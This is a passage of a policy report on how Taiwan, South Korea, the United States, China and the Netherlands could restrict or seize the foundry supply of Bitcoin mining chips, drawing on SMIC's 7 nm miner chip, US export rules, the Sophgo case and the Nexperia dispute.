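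Samsung is the most realistic alternative to TSMC, and the reported 2 nm orders from MicroBT and Canaan suggest that it still wants to make mining chips. Its capacity may be limited, though. DIGITIMES analyst Eric Chen judged that capacity was still small when MicroBT became a customer of Samsung's first 3 nm process. Garreffa's article for TweakTown lists Bitmain and Apple among the first customers for TSMC's 2 nm process, so TSMC may also find mining chips useful while a process is new.

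Samsung's chips may be less efficient than their node suggests. Shilov's *Samsung's First 3nm GAA Chip Found in Cryptominer* reports that the MicroBT machine with the 3 nm chip consumes 22 J/TH, while nicosmid puts machines with 5 nm chips in the mid-teens. Part of the difference may come from MicroBT's circuit design, but Bitmain could not count on keeping its efficiency if it moved to Samsung.

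### The SMIC chip in a mining machine

In late 2021, the Bitcoin Magazine opinion piece *Bitcoin Mining And The Global Semiconductor Shortage Are On A Collision Course* named Intel, Samsung and TSMC as the only companies able to make chips at 7 nm or below. According to MinerVa, however, SMIC had been making the chip for its Bitcoin miner since July of that year. SMIC had not announced its 7 nm process, which became widely known only in 2022, when TechInsights took the miner apart. TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called the chip the most advanced product TechInsights had seen from SMIC.

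Specialists disagreed about whether SMIC's process should be called 7 nm. Clarke, in *Misplaced outrage over near-7nm SMIC chip*, thought it was closer to 10 nm and noted that the industry had expected it, since an earlier Chinese designer had already taped out a chip on it. Jones (2022), in *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, found that the spacing between features was similar to TSMC's 10 nm process or looser. But SMIC had used more compact circuit layouts to fit 89 million transistors into a square millimetre, about as many as in the first 7 nm processes from TSMC and Samsung, and he judged it an acceptable 7 nm alternative. The label matters much less to a miner than the energy per hash, which can't be determined from transistor density alone.

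The process first turned up in a mining machine because mining chips are small, and small chips are more likely to be free of defects. In the yield model above, 82% of MinerVa's chips would be perfect at one defect per square centimetre. For an 800 mm² chip, about the size of a large AI processor, the figure would be 0.03%, or one in 3,000. Makers of large chips add spare circuits so that some damaged chips still work, but they start with far fewer perfect ones.

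Mining chips also tolerate damage well, because if one copy of the hashing circuit fails, the others can continue. Tom's Hardware's *Samsung First to GAA Node, Beating Intel and TSMC* contrasts this with a phone processor, whose many different parts cannot replace one another. Occasional wrong hashes are also tolerable, because the machine can recheck the rare result that seems to win and discard it if it is wrong.

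Mining chips also need very little memory. TechInsights initially thought that SMIC had probably shrunk its logic circuits but not its memory cells. That would be a serious drawback in most processors but would hardly matter in a miner.

SMIC made the chip without extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the newest way of printing fine patterns, because export controls keep those machines out of China. Abt explains in *SMIC's Next Generation Process* that older deep ultraviolet equipment can print 7 nm features, though the process is more complex, and that examining a chip cannot reveal which tools made it. The discovery therefore doesn't prove that SMIC can make such chips without foreign equipment.

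SMIC has improved since. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) found a newer SMIC process in Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone chip. Ahmad and Wagner (2026), in *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?*, put its density on par with that of TSMC's 6 nm process. It remains well short of the 5 nm processes at TSMC and Samsung. TechInsights' *Can China even build data center AI chips?* (2026) predicts that yields will be too low for large AI chips. That problem would matter much less for a chip of 19.3 mm².

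SMIC's capacity is a bigger obstacle than its technology. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading-edge chip output by 5x in two years* gives two conflicting estimates of China's output at 7 nm and 5 nm. The Japanese newspaper Nikkei puts it below 20,000 wafers a month, while SemiAnalysis expected SMIC to approach 50,000 in 2025. The bank UBS estimates 30,000 to 50,000 for everything from 28 nm down, which makes Nikkei's figure more believable. Supplying the network's 2025 growth with MinerVa's chip would have taken about 25,000 wafers a month, more than Nikkei's estimate of China's entire advanced output.

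*China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* (Liang and Li, 2026) describes the competition for those wafers among designers of AI chips. SMIC's factories as a whole ran at 93.7% of capacity in the second quarter of 2026, and the company could not meet demand even while raising prices, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices* (2026). The Chinese government, which classes cryptocurrency mining as an obsolete industry, would have to take wafers from its AI programme to supply miners. If it gave miners a tenth of 20,000 wafers a month, the chips made in a year would provide about 21 EH/s, or 2% of the network's hashrate.

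That could change if China meets its reported target of 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years. But SMIC has bought some machines that it cannot yet use because it lacks the equipment that goes with them.

### What an older chip costs to run

A chip from a less advanced factory can still mine, so its main disadvantage is a higher electricity bill. One J/TH equals one kilowatt per PH/s, so at 15 J/TH, 1 PH/s draws 15 kilowatts and uses 360 kilowatt-hours a day. At $0.05 per kilowatt-hour, that costs $18 a day, compared with $36 at 30 J/TH.

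Whether the extra $18 matters depends on the hashprice, which has fallen sharply since 2021. Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series* (2025) gives an average of $39.82 for November 2025, with a low of $35.06 on the 22nd. A year later, CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) put it at about $25.70.

| Date | Hashprice | Left after electricity at 15 J/TH | Left after electricity at 30 J/TH |
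|---|---|---|---|
| 2021, low end of the range | $200 | $182 | $164 |
| November 2025, average | $39.82 | $21.82 | $3.82 |
| 22 November 2025 | $35.06 | $17.06 | −$0.94 |
| 30 November 2026 | $25.70 | $7.70 | −$10.30 |

In 2021 a miner who could get only the older kind of chip gave up about a tenth of the daily margin. In late 2026 a miner with only that kind of chip loses money running the machine unless electricity costs less than about 3.6 cents per kilowatt-hour. At 5 cents, the break-even efficiency is 21.4 J/TH, so even the 3 nm MicroBT machine, at 22 J/TH, runs at a slight loss. The German market report *Bitcoin Kurs* (2026) says miners were turning off their older machines in November 2026.

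A state's power to deny good chips is therefore greatest when mining is least profitable, but that is also when miners want fewer new machines. At the 2021 launch price of $30 per TH/s, 1 PH/s of new hardware costs $30,000. A miner earning a margin of $7.70 a day would need more than ten years to recover that, and more than five even at half the price.

Being cut off from the next generation of chips will do less harm if those chips are only a little better. Similarly, nicosmid argues that the owner of a 19 J/TH fleet has much less reason to upgrade if the best new machine uses 16 J/TH than if it uses 10.

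### Denying one buyer or all of them

A ban on one country's miners has very different effects from a ban on all miners. Suppose the network runs at 1,000 EH/s, of which one country has 100 EH/s, and every machine uses 30 J/TH. Each PH/s earns $40 a day (the hashprice) and uses $36 of electricity, which leaves the miner $4.

If foundries refuse to supply only that country, miners elsewhere can replace their machines with 15 J/TH models and run twice the hashrate on the same electricity. The network grows to 1,900 EH/s. The total payout to miners stays the same, so the hashprice drops to about $21 after the difficulty adjusts. Miners with new machines pay $18 for electricity and keep $3. The denied country's miners, whose machines work as they did before, still pay $36 and lose $15.

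If foundries refuse to supply anyone, the difficulty doesn't rise, the hashprice stays at $40 and the country's miners keep earning $4. They are better off under this general ban than under the one aimed at them. The example assumes a constant bitcoin price and ignores the cost of the new machines, but the direction of the effect doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) reports that Bitcoin's mining difficulty adjusted down and then up within a month. In early November 2026 the average block took 11 minutes and 1 second, and on 14 November the difficulty fell by 9.13%, so each remaining machine earned about 10% more bitcoin. Hashrate then returned, the average block time fell to 9 minutes and 18 seconds, and on 27 November the difficulty rose by 7.61%. Over the same four weeks the price of bitcoin fell from about $81,300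 to $59,900, a loss that difficulty adjustments do not directly offset for miners.

How efficient a substitute chip must be also depends on whether the ban applies to one country or to all. A country facing a ban alone needs chips about as efficient as those its rivals can buy, and SMIC's 7 nm process is unlikely to provide them. If Taiwan and South Korea stopped supplying everyone, SMIC's chips would only have to compete with machines already in use. Miners using SMIC's chips would still lose money at the hashprice of late 2026 without very cheap electricity, but SMIC would be one of the few remaining sources of new chips, and the Chinese government would have authority over it.

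## Restricting what a foundry may make and for whom

Taiwan and South Korea can each regulate exports from the foundry in their own territory. The United States has few of the relevant fabs, but it has done more than either to decide whom TSMC may supply, by regulating chips that foreign factories make with American technology. Dutch and Japanese companies make machines that an advanced fab needs, which gives their governments influence over the same factories, though it takes longer to have an effect.

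### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan requires a permit to export strategic high-tech commodities, which are goods with possible military uses. A mining chip fits that description poorly because it can only compute hashes. But Taiwan also keeps a list of foreign organisations to which its companies may not ship without permission. The government added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 and could add Bitmain in the same way. It would need a security reason for restricting Bitmain, but it would not have to argue that mining chips are dangerous.

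Taiwan has also tried using chip exports as leverage in a purely diplomatic dispute. In September 2025 it announced that it would require approval to export 47 kinds of semiconductor products to South Africa, which had downgraded Taiwan's office there. It suspended the plan within days, too soon to test anything beyond the government's ability to announce a restriction quickly.

South Korea has two relevant laws, but neither is well suited to stopping sales of mining chips. Its Foreign Trade Act requires permits for listed strategic goods, and for unlisted goods that an exporter has reason to think will help someone make weapons. Its industrial technology law protects "national core technologies", which include advanced chipmaking processes. The government could use that law to stop Samsung from giving its process to a foreign company, but MicroBT buys finished chips, and the process stays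 in Samsung's fab. The government would probably have to change its list of controlled goods before it could stop those sales, and doing so would take customers from Samsung's foundry, which wants more of them.

### How American law reaches a fab in Taiwan

The main American instrument is the Entity List, maintained by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. The standard for listing is broad. According to the Bureau's *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), officials need reasonable cause to believe, from specific facts, that an organisation is involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them by unanimous vote. The government doesn't have to give notice or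 invite comments before changing the list.

A listing on its own usually doesn't stop a Taiwanese foundry. It covers goods "subject to" American export regulations, which normally means goods from the United States or goods with enough American content. A wafer made in Taiwan normally falls outside. The foreign direct product rule brings it in, as follows:

1. The government lists the designer and attaches a footnote to its entry. Footnote 4, which it uses for companies that support China's development of advanced computing chips, extends the listing to certain foreign-made goods.
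2. Someone then has to ask how the foundry made the chip. The test is met if the chip is the direct product of specified American technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. One major component of the plant is enough.
3. A modern fab will almost certainly meet this test. The Bureau's position is that nobody produces advanced chips without American technology, software and tools.
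4. The designer must also have a part in the transaction, for example as the buyer or the end user, and the foundry must know this or have reason to know it.
5. If all of this holds, the chip is subject to American law even if it never enters the United States. The foundry needs a licence to deliver it, and the Bureau can adopt a presumption that it will refuse.

TSMC has practical reasons to comply. Civil penalties can reach twice the value of the transactions, and the company depends on American suppliers for machines, parts and service.

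Huawei's case shows the difference the foreign direct product rule makes. As Taiwan News recounts, the United States listed Huawei in May 2019 and extended the restrictions to foreign sales of chips in 2020. TSMC kept supplying Huawei after the listing and stopped only when the extension took effect in September 2020.

If Washington added Bitmain to the Entity List without a footnote, TSMC could probably keep making Bitmain's existing chips. The listing would still hurt Bitmain, because chip designers rely on American software. Canaan, another designer of mining chips, reports that it depends on suppliers in several countries, including the United States, for electronic design automation tools, the programs engineers use to lay out and check a chip. Without these tools, a designer would struggle to produce its next chip.

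The government can also write to a foundry directly. In January 2025 the Bureau clarified that it may notify a company that particular foreign-made goods are subject to American rules. Either of two senior officials can authorise the notice, and a written version must follow an oral one within two working days. The goods still have to meet one of the existing foreign direct product rules, so a letter alone would probably not cover an ordinary mining chip for an unlisted customer.

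### The foundry due diligence rule

On 16 January 2025 the United States changed how foundries must check their customers' chips. Until then, foundries were supposed to treat a product as suspicious if it had more than 50 billion transistors and high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that AI processors use. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why officials thought this was inadequate. Some chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the performance limits. Customers could misstate what a chip would do, contracts could bar the foundry from analysing the design file, and even an engineer with the file might find the chip's performance hard to judge.

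The new rule relies on facts that a foundry can check. It applies to any logic chip made at the 16/14 nm node or below, or with non-planar transistors, which rise above the silicon surface instead of lying flat. When a foundry or packaging company wants to export such a chip, it must presume that the chip is a controlled AI processor for data centres. The foundry can overcome the presumption in three ways:

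- **Through the designer.** A designer that the government has approved or authorised supplies a datasheet or other statement showing that the chip's performance is below the limits.
- **Through its own packaging.** The foundry packages the chip outside China, Macau and other countries under US arms embargoes, and attests to the number of transistors in the finished package.
- **Through an approved packager.** A packaging company on the government's list makes the same attestation.

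For both packaging routes, the finished package must have fewer than 30 billion transistors. If it has no high-bandwidth memory, the limit rises to 35 billion for exports in 2027 and 40 billion from 2029. (The text doesn't mention 2028.) The foundry can estimate the count by multiplying the chip's area by the number of transistors its process can fit per square millimetre. This usually overstates the total, so a chip whose estimate is under the limit is safely within it. If the estimate is close to the limit, the foundry can use design software to get a better count.

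The original list of approved designers had 33 companies, among them Apple, Nvidia, Intel and Block, whose Proto business designs mining chips. The list of approved packagers had 24, including TSMC and Samsung themselves.

"Authorised" designers have a more temporary status. They must have their headquarters in Taiwan or in one of two groups of countries that the United States trusts on export controls, and they can't have a parent company in China. The foundry has to vet them with a standard questionnaire and report its sales to them every quarter. Bitmain and MicroBT can't become approved or authorised because they are Chinese. Canaan and Bitdeer can't be authorised because their head offices are in Singapore, which is in neither group.

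### Whether a mining chip would pass

A typical mining chip passes easily if the right company packages it. The MinerVa chip, at 19.3 mm² and 89 million transistors per square millimetre, has about 1.7 billion transistors. A 20 mm² chip on a 3 nm process, at a generous 300 million per square millimetre, would have 6 billion, a fifth of the limit. The limit applies to each package, so the number of chips in the mining machine doesn't matter.

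The chip would also pass the rule's performance test, but no one is entitled to vouch for its performance. The rule scores a chip by its peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in which it multiplies two numbers and adds a third. A score of 4,800, equivalent to 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second, puts a chip in the most restricted class. A chip with a lower score can still fall in that class if its performance is high for its area. SHA-256 uses additions, rotations and logical operations but no multiplication, so a chip that only computes hashes should score zero.

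The practical way for Bitmain to overcome the presumption is to have TSMC or an approved company package the chip outside China and attest that it has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The chip then needs no AI-chip licence, and the quarterly reports don't apply because the foundry isn't relying on an authorised designer. The rule doesn't cover chips made on an older planar process, such as the 28 nm BM1385.

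If Bitmain instead sent unpackaged chips to a Chinese packager that isn't on the list, TSMC couldn't use either packaging route. It would have to treat the mining chip as a data-centre AI processor, even though the chip cannot multiply, and would need a licence to ship it to China. The rule gives designers a strong reason to have their chips packaged elsewhere, but it doesn't stop them from mining or selling machines.

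Canaan names the rule in its annual report as a possible cause of delays and higher costs. It also relies on a limited number of packaging and testing companies, and warns that it might not find replacements if trade rules change. A shortage of approved packaging capacity seems more likely than a refusal over the chip itself.

The rule has changed little since. The Bureau of Industry and Security corrected the rule's licensing entry in February 2025. Designers that hadn't applied for approval were originally to lose their authorised status after 13 April 2026. The bureau's *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) moved that date to 31 December 2026, which makes no difference to Bitmain or MicroBT. After that date, a designer that applies for approval counts as authorised for at most 180 days.

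The foundry rule has outlasted the better-known AI Diffusion Rule. Miller & Chevalier, a US law firm, notes that the Bureau published the foundry rule a day after the diffusion rule, a worldwide system of licences for AI chips that was controversial from the start. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the diffusion rule.

### The Sophgo case

According to Data Center Dynamics, Bitmain's co-founder and chair, Micree Zhan, founded the Beijing chip designer Sophgo in 2019 and reportedly owned more than 20% of it indirectly. Tom's Hardware's *US gov't set to ban Huawei intermediary Sophgo over AI chip supplies* puts the stake at 23%, held through an investment company. Sophgo worked on AI chips, separately from Bitmain's mining-machine business, but both companies were TSMC customers.

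In October 2024 TechInsights took apart a Huawei AI processor, the Ascend 910B, and found a chip made by TSMC. Huawei had been unable to buy such chips lawfully from TSMC for four years. TSMC matched the chip to one that Sophgo had ordered, stopped supplying Sophgo and alerted the American and Taiwanese authorities. TSMC announced the halt that same month, according to Silicon UK.

Chips ordered in Sophgo's name allegedly ended up with Huawei. Sophgo denied this in a statement on its website, saying it had "never been engaged in any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei" (quoted in Malay Mail, 2025).

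In November 2024 the US government ordered TSMC to halt shipments of certain advanced chips, extending the response well beyond one customer. On 16 January 2025 it put 16 companies on the Entity List, 14 in China and two in Singapore, half of them with Sophgo or a variant of it in their names. Reuters' *US blacklists company that ordered TSMC chip found in Huawei processor* (2025) describes the chip as illegally incorporated into Huawei's product. The listing cites only a risk of diversion to Huawei, along with the companies' work on advanced computing chips and their sales to Chinese public security bodies. The government did not have to prove that Sophgo had diverted anything.

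All 16 entries carry footnote 4, which extends the restrictions to chips that foreign foundries make. The Bureau reviews licence applications with a presumption of denial. Goods already on their way to the companies were exempt if they arrived by 18 February, but the exemption did not cover wafers still in the fab.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo about three months before the law required it to treat the company as a listed buyer. A foundry with a lot to lose may act on suspicion, so the threat of American penalties is more powerful than the list of formal bans suggests. Press reports in April 2025 put TSMC's possible penalty at $1 billion or more.

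The 16 listed companies included Sophgo's corporate entities but not Bitmain, which merely shared an important shareholder with Sophgo. Bitmain's trade with TSMC seems to have continued, since Garreffa later reported that its next chips would use TSMC's 2 nm process. But the case showed how quickly Bitmain could lose its foundry if Washington came to treat it as part of the same network.

### Equipment controls and SMIC

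Export controls on chipmaking machines target the fab instead of the designer. They matter most for SMIC, the obvious alternative for a Chinese designer that has lost access to TSMC and Samsung. The United States added SMIC to its Entity List in December 2020, and in October 2022 it restricted equipment for advanced Chinese fabs and the help Americans could give those fabs.

American equipment makers have foreign rivals, however, so Washington needed Japan and the Netherlands, home of the lithography company ASML, to restrict exports too. It gave them a reason to do so by changing its own rules. Foreign goods with only a little American content usually fall outside US export rules, but the United States removed that exemption for certain immersion lithography machines, which print fine patterns through a film of water, when they are for advanced production. Any American content then brought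 such a machine under US law, unless the exporting country already controlled it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security records that Japan put this equipment on its control list in July 2023, about nine months after the American controls of October 2022, and that the Netherlands did so in September 2024, about 23 months after them. The Dutch had restricted some more advanced machines earlier. Chinese fabs bought large amounts of equipment in the meantime.

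The January 2025 rule also closed a gap in the American list. A related rule of December 2024 had restricted foreign-made equipment for 16 named organisations. The newer rule covers any site in China that produces advanced logic or memory chips, whether or not the US government has listed its owner, so a company can no longer escape the restriction by opening a fab under a new name.

Equipment controls limit how fast SMIC can add capacity and make repairs harder, but SMIC keeps the machines it already owns and can still choose its customers. It has already made a mining chip. The Dutch and Japanese governments could in theory put pressure on TSMC by withholding parts and service. That would threaten production of phones, cars and AI processors as well as mining chips, so it is hard to imagine either government doing it over Bitcoin.

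### Comparing the instruments

The speeds below are estimates based on the cases above. The legal judgments assume the target is an ordinary mining-chip designer with no known link to weapons or AI.

| Instrument | Speed | Legal footing | Need for allies | Cost to the state using it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan lists the designer | Days to weeks | Good, with a security reason | None to stop TSMC; South Korea to close off Samsung | Little lost revenue; possible Chinese retaliation |
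| South Korea requires a permit | Months | Weak without a change to its controlled goods | Taiwan, or the designer turns to TSMC | Samsung loses customers it wants |
| US lists the designer, with a footnote | Weeks to months | Broad power, but footnote 4 is written for AI chips | None on paper; cooperation for enforcement | Fewer new machines for American miners; friction with allies |
| US sends a foundry a notice | Days | Strong only if a product rule already covers the chip | As above | Friction with the foundry and its government |
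| US foundry due diligence rule | Already in force | Poor, because mining chips pass | Honest reporting by packagers abroad | Paperwork, including an estimated 375 more licence applications a year |
| Dutch and Japanese equipment controls | Months to years | Good against a Chinese fab, none against a designer | Each other and the US | Lost equipment sales |

Taiwan is best placed to act both quickly and on firm legal ground, but it has less reason than the United States to want a fight with Beijing over Bitcoin. The United States has wider reach but a weaker legal basis. That weakness is easier to fix than it looks, because export rules are exempt from the usual requirement to consult the public. The US government could write a footnote for mining chips and bring it into force on publication.

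Washington has also begun to use licences to influence how foundries divide their capacity. A Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) rule on AI-chip sales to China requires exporters to show that production for China won't divert foundry capacity from American customers. A similar condition on mining chips could give American designers priority over Chinese ones without banning anyone.

The harm to American miners is a serious obstacle. They run a large share of the network, mostly on Bitmain machines. If Washington cut off Bitmain everywhere, they could keep running the machines they own but would have trouble expanding until MicroBT or a newcomer could supply more. China could also respond with rules it adopted in 2021 to counter foreign laws that stop Chinese companies from dealing with companies in third countries. Canaan lists these rules among its risks.

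### How restrictions fail

A government can restrict the wrong company or the wrong feature of a chip. Listing Sophgo would not stop Bitmain's supply, and neither would tightening a transistor limit that mining chips already fall below by a factor of five. A government might also list one subsidiary while another places the orders. Signs of these mistakes include the designer's new machines still arriving on schedule, laboratories finding chips in them from the same foundry and process as before, and a new foundry customer placing orders that resemble the listed company's.

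The foundry may also not know who will use the chip, because it deals with the company that places the order and may not see that company's customers. The questionnaire for authorised designers covers some of the usual warning signs, such as a freight company named as the final destination or a buyer who seems to be paying too much. Sophgo passed whatever checks TSMC had in place, and the problem was discovered when someone took apart a finished product, after the chips had left the fab.

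Not knowing who will use the chips matters less when a state bans all mining chips, because an engineer who can examine the design will recognise the repeated hashing circuit, whoever placed the order. But a state that wants to deny chips only to one country's miners has to track the machines through dealers and resale, long after the foundry has made the chips.

An ally's refusal is harder to overcome. The foreign direct product rule legally applies to Samsung as it does to TSMC, since both use American tools. But American officials need the host government's cooperation to inspect sites and question staff, and South Korea might not want to help take business from Samsung. If Taiwan or the United States cut Bitmain off from TSMC and South Korea did not follow, Bitmain could move its next chip to Samsung in perhaps 12 to 18 months.

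The early signs that a designer was switching foundries would be public. The South Korean government would publish no matching restriction, or would grant exemptions to one. Later, the designer's filings might show a new foundry or large prepayments for wafers. The network's hashrate would not reflect the move until much later.

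## Taking control of a fab or its output

"Seizing production" can mean ordering a fab to serve some customers before others, requisitioning its finished chips, taking over the company's management, or capturing the site by force. No government is known to have done any of these things with mining chips, so the evidence has to come from other goods.

How much mining power a state gains depends on what it seizes. Miners added about 5 EH/s a week in 2025, so a state that requisitioned two weeks' worth of finished chips from a warehouse would gain about 10 EH/s, or 1% of the network. The unfinished wafers in the fab could be worth ten times as much, but only to someone able to finish them.

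### Priority orders and requisition

Under the US Defense Production Act of 1950, the President can require a company to accept an order and fill it ahead of its other business. The order must promote the national defence, which the Act defines broadly enough to include energy supply and critical infrastructure. The buyer still pays, and the company can refuse an order for something it doesn't normally supply. Most of the Act's powers lapse unless Congress renews them, so an analyst should check that they are in force.

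Washington could send such an order to TSMC in Arizona or Samsung in Texas, but not to their fabs in Asia. The order would only move a customer up the queue. If no mining chip was already in production at the site, the customer would have to bring a design and wait for a tape-out. Officials would also find it hard to explain what mining has to do with national defence. They might point to the bitcoin reserve that President Trump created in March 2025, but a government can own bitcoin without mining any.

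Threatening to use the Act can be enough to get information. During the 2021 shortage, Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo asked chip companies about their inventories and backlogs and warned that she could compel them to answer. TSMC was among those that replied.

The Act originally let the President requisition goods as well, but Congress allowed that power to lapse in 1953. In 1952, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Other statutes still let the President take over a plant whose operator refuses certain compulsory military orders.

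The EU Chips Act of 2023 has a narrower version of the priority order. EU governments must first declare a crisis, which requires a chip shortage serious enough to harm critical sectors such as health, energy or defence. The European Commission can then require fabs to put crisis-relevant orders first, at a fair price, if they have a special status under the Act or agreed to this obligation in return for public money. Mining isn't one of the critical sectors, and TSMC's planned factory in Dresden will make chips at 12 nm and above, using much older processes than the newest mining chips need.

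Taiwan and South Korea matter more because they have the fabs. Taiwan's President can issue an emergency decree to avert imminent danger or deal with a serious economic crisis, but the legislature must confirm it within ten days. Taiwan's mobilisation law then allows requisitions. South Korea's Requisition Act covers goods and facilities that the armed forces need in war or a comparable emergency. Its Price Stabilization Act, which also applies in peacetime, lets the government direct producers' output and sales for up to five months when a shortage threatens the economy or daily life.

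Taiwan and South Korea have both taken control of factory output quickly when they had a good reason. In early 2020, Taiwan used its disease-control law to requisition all the face masks its factories made, and South Korea ordered mask makers to sell 80% of their output through public channels. A shortage of mining machines wouldn't threaten anyone's health, so neither government could easily justify taking control of mining chips in the same way in peacetime. In a war, the legal obstacle would mostly disappear, but making mining chips would be a low priority for fabs.

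### The Dutch Goods Availability Act

Under the Dutch Goods Availability Act, a minister can issue orders that he or she judges necessary to keep goods available in war, under threat of war or in related emergencies. The original text, *Wet van 10 Juli 1952* in the official gazette Staatsblad (1952), defines goods as property of every kind, including intangible property. The minister can forbid the holder to alter, move or process goods without permission. If the holder disobeys, the minister can correct the violation at the holder's expense and require the holder's staff to help. Deliberate disobedience is punishable by up to two years in prison. The state must compensate holders for damage that an order causes.

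The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) notes that the Act contains no further criteria for using these powers, which seems to leave the minister wide discretion. The Act doesn't make the state the owner of the company or put a minister in charge of running it.

### The Nexperia case

Nexperia, based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen, makes simple chips used in large numbers in cars and household electronics. The Chinese group Wingtech bought it in 2019. The United States put Wingtech on the Entity List in December 2024, and on 29 September 2025 it extended the list's restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones. That included Nexperia, although the company noted that it had a 60-day grace period.

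The next day, Dutch economy minister Vincent Karremans used the Goods Availability Act for the first time since 1952. His order, as the law firm Loyens & Loeff describes it, barred Nexperia from changing its assets, intellectual property, operations or personnel for up to a year. Karremans suspected the chief executive, Zhang Xuezheng, of improperly moving production capacity, money and technology to a foreign company that Zhang owned. The government announced the order in *Minister of Economic Affairs invokes Goods Availability Act* (2025), saying the minister could block or reverse harmful company decisions while normal production continued. This power was closer to a veto than to the control of Nexperia that press reports described.

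Other Nexperia directors went to the Enterprise Chamber, the business court of the Amsterdam Court of Appeal, which took control away from the owner. In October the court suspended Zhang, appointed a temporary director with the deciding vote, and transferred all but one of the shares to an administrator. Wingtech's holding company still owns the shares but can't use most of the votes. The court's reasons, according to Taylor Wessing, included Nexperia's very large wafer orders from a struggling Chinese company in which Zhang had a stake. The Government of the Netherlands says in its *Update on invoking Goods Availability Act* (2025) that it had no part in the court's decision.

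China had no power over the court, but it could stop exports from Nexperia's packaging plant in Dongguan. On 4 October its commerce ministry banned Nexperia's Chinese unit and subcontractors from exporting certain finished products. Nexperia had no quick replacement for the packaging done in China. About 70% of the chips it made in Europe went there for packaging, according to a Reuters report in Malay Mail (2025), and Bloomberg's *Nexperia Says Payment Dispute Led to Supply Break With China* (2025) reports that the Dongguan plant handled about half of the company's total volume.

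Nexperia's Chinese units then stopped following instructions from head office in Nijmegen, which accused them of refusing to pay for wafers and opening unauthorised bank accounts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese court freezes $318 million in Nexperia assets*. On 26 October Nexperia stopped sending wafers to Dongguan. The Chinese unit disputed the non-payment claim, according to Caixin's *Nexperia Halts Wafer Supply to Chinese Unit Amid Deepening Spat* (2025). Head office also told customers that it could not vouch for chips made in China since 13 October, as Evertiq reported in *Nexperia Warns of China chip risks; German auto industry responds* (2025), so carmakers offered chips from Dongguan had to worry about their safety as well as their supply.

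The shortage reached car factories within four weeks of the export ban. Honda stopped production at its plant in Celaya, Mexico (Saha, 2025, *Honda halts Mexico car production amid chip supply disputes*), and cut back in the United States and Canada. Bosch, which supplies parts to carmakers, temporarily shut three factories in Germany and Portugal, according to Chiang and Hsiao in *Nexperia chip disruptions continue to weigh on global automakers*. The price of some chips rose from a few Chinese cents to two or three yuan, more than ten times the old price.

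Both governments backed down in November. On 1 November, after a trade deal with the United States, China announced exemptions from its ban, which it later extended to chips for civilian use. TechInformed's *China eases Nexperia chip export curbs for civilian use* reports that Volkswagen then received its first deliveries. On 19 November Karremans suspended his order and called China's measures a show of goodwill. Nexperia's one remaining duty under the order was to tell the minister about any transfer of production equipment or knowledge between its sites.

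In February 2026, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal left its measures in place, including Zhang's suspension. It acknowledged in its announcement, *Enterprise Chamber orders investigation at Nexperia*, that the rift had severely disrupted production. In August, a court in Dongguan froze Nexperia's stakes in its Chinese businesses until 2029, while Wingtech pursued a claim for 8 billion yuan in damages. Nexperia responded in November with its own suit, for $2 billion according to Wingtech.

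On 11 November 2026 the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech to drop two of its claims in China and to stop obstructing Nexperia's business, with fines of up to €300 million. Wingtech says it will appeal and that the ruling has no effect in China. The court-appointed officials may now look for new investors (Evertiq, *Nexperia officials to sound out investors*, 2026). Wingtech claims they proposed leaving it the Chinese business and giving outsiders control of the rest. The officials deny that they are currently trying to divide the company.

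### Why control of one stage was not enough

A finished chip needs both a wafer and a package. After October 2025 the Dutch side had wafers but too little packaging capacity, while the Chinese side could package chips but had no regular supply of wafers. Each side could therefore delay the other's products but could not complete its own.

The Dutch law could not solve this. It allows the minister to demand compliance outside the Netherlands, so in theory an order could apply in Dongguan, but Dutch inspectors can't enter a Chinese factory to enforce it. Nexperia's wafer fabs are also outside the Netherlands, in Hamburg and near Manchester, but the German and British governments were friendly. Owning the Chinese businesses didn't help either, because Nexperia held 100% of the shares in several of them and their managers still ignored it.

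A year later, each side was building what it lacked. Nexperia is adding packaging capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines. John Chang, who runs the Chinese unit, says it now has a local supply chain from design to manufacture and has cut delivery times for some parts from 12–16 weeks to 4–6, according to ABC Color's *Nexperia China asegura que cadena local de producción de chips abarca todos* (2026). Chang has an interest in reassuring customers, and the unit is still moving existing products to its new suppliers. Even a partial success shows how a seizure can encourage the other side to make itself independent, though Nexperia's chips are far easier to make than a 3 nm mining chip.

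The intervention achieved part of its purpose. Karremans wanted to keep technology and production capacity in Europe, and the European fabs remained outside Wingtech's control. But he could not maintain the supply of finished chips, because China's countermove affected a stage of production he did not control.

The main risk for a government that seizes mining chips is that it may be unable to build them into working machines. TSMC and other companies can package the chips outside China, and US rules already give Chinese designers a reason to have this done. But if Taiwan requisitioned Bitmain's chips, China could tell Bitmain to withhold its circuit boards, control software and technical help. Taiwan might be able to manage without them, since hobbyists have designed an open-source miner, the Bitaxe, around Bitmain chips without the company's help. Scaling that up to industrial machines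 would take months of engineering, plus factories to build the boards.

### What a captured fab needs to keep running

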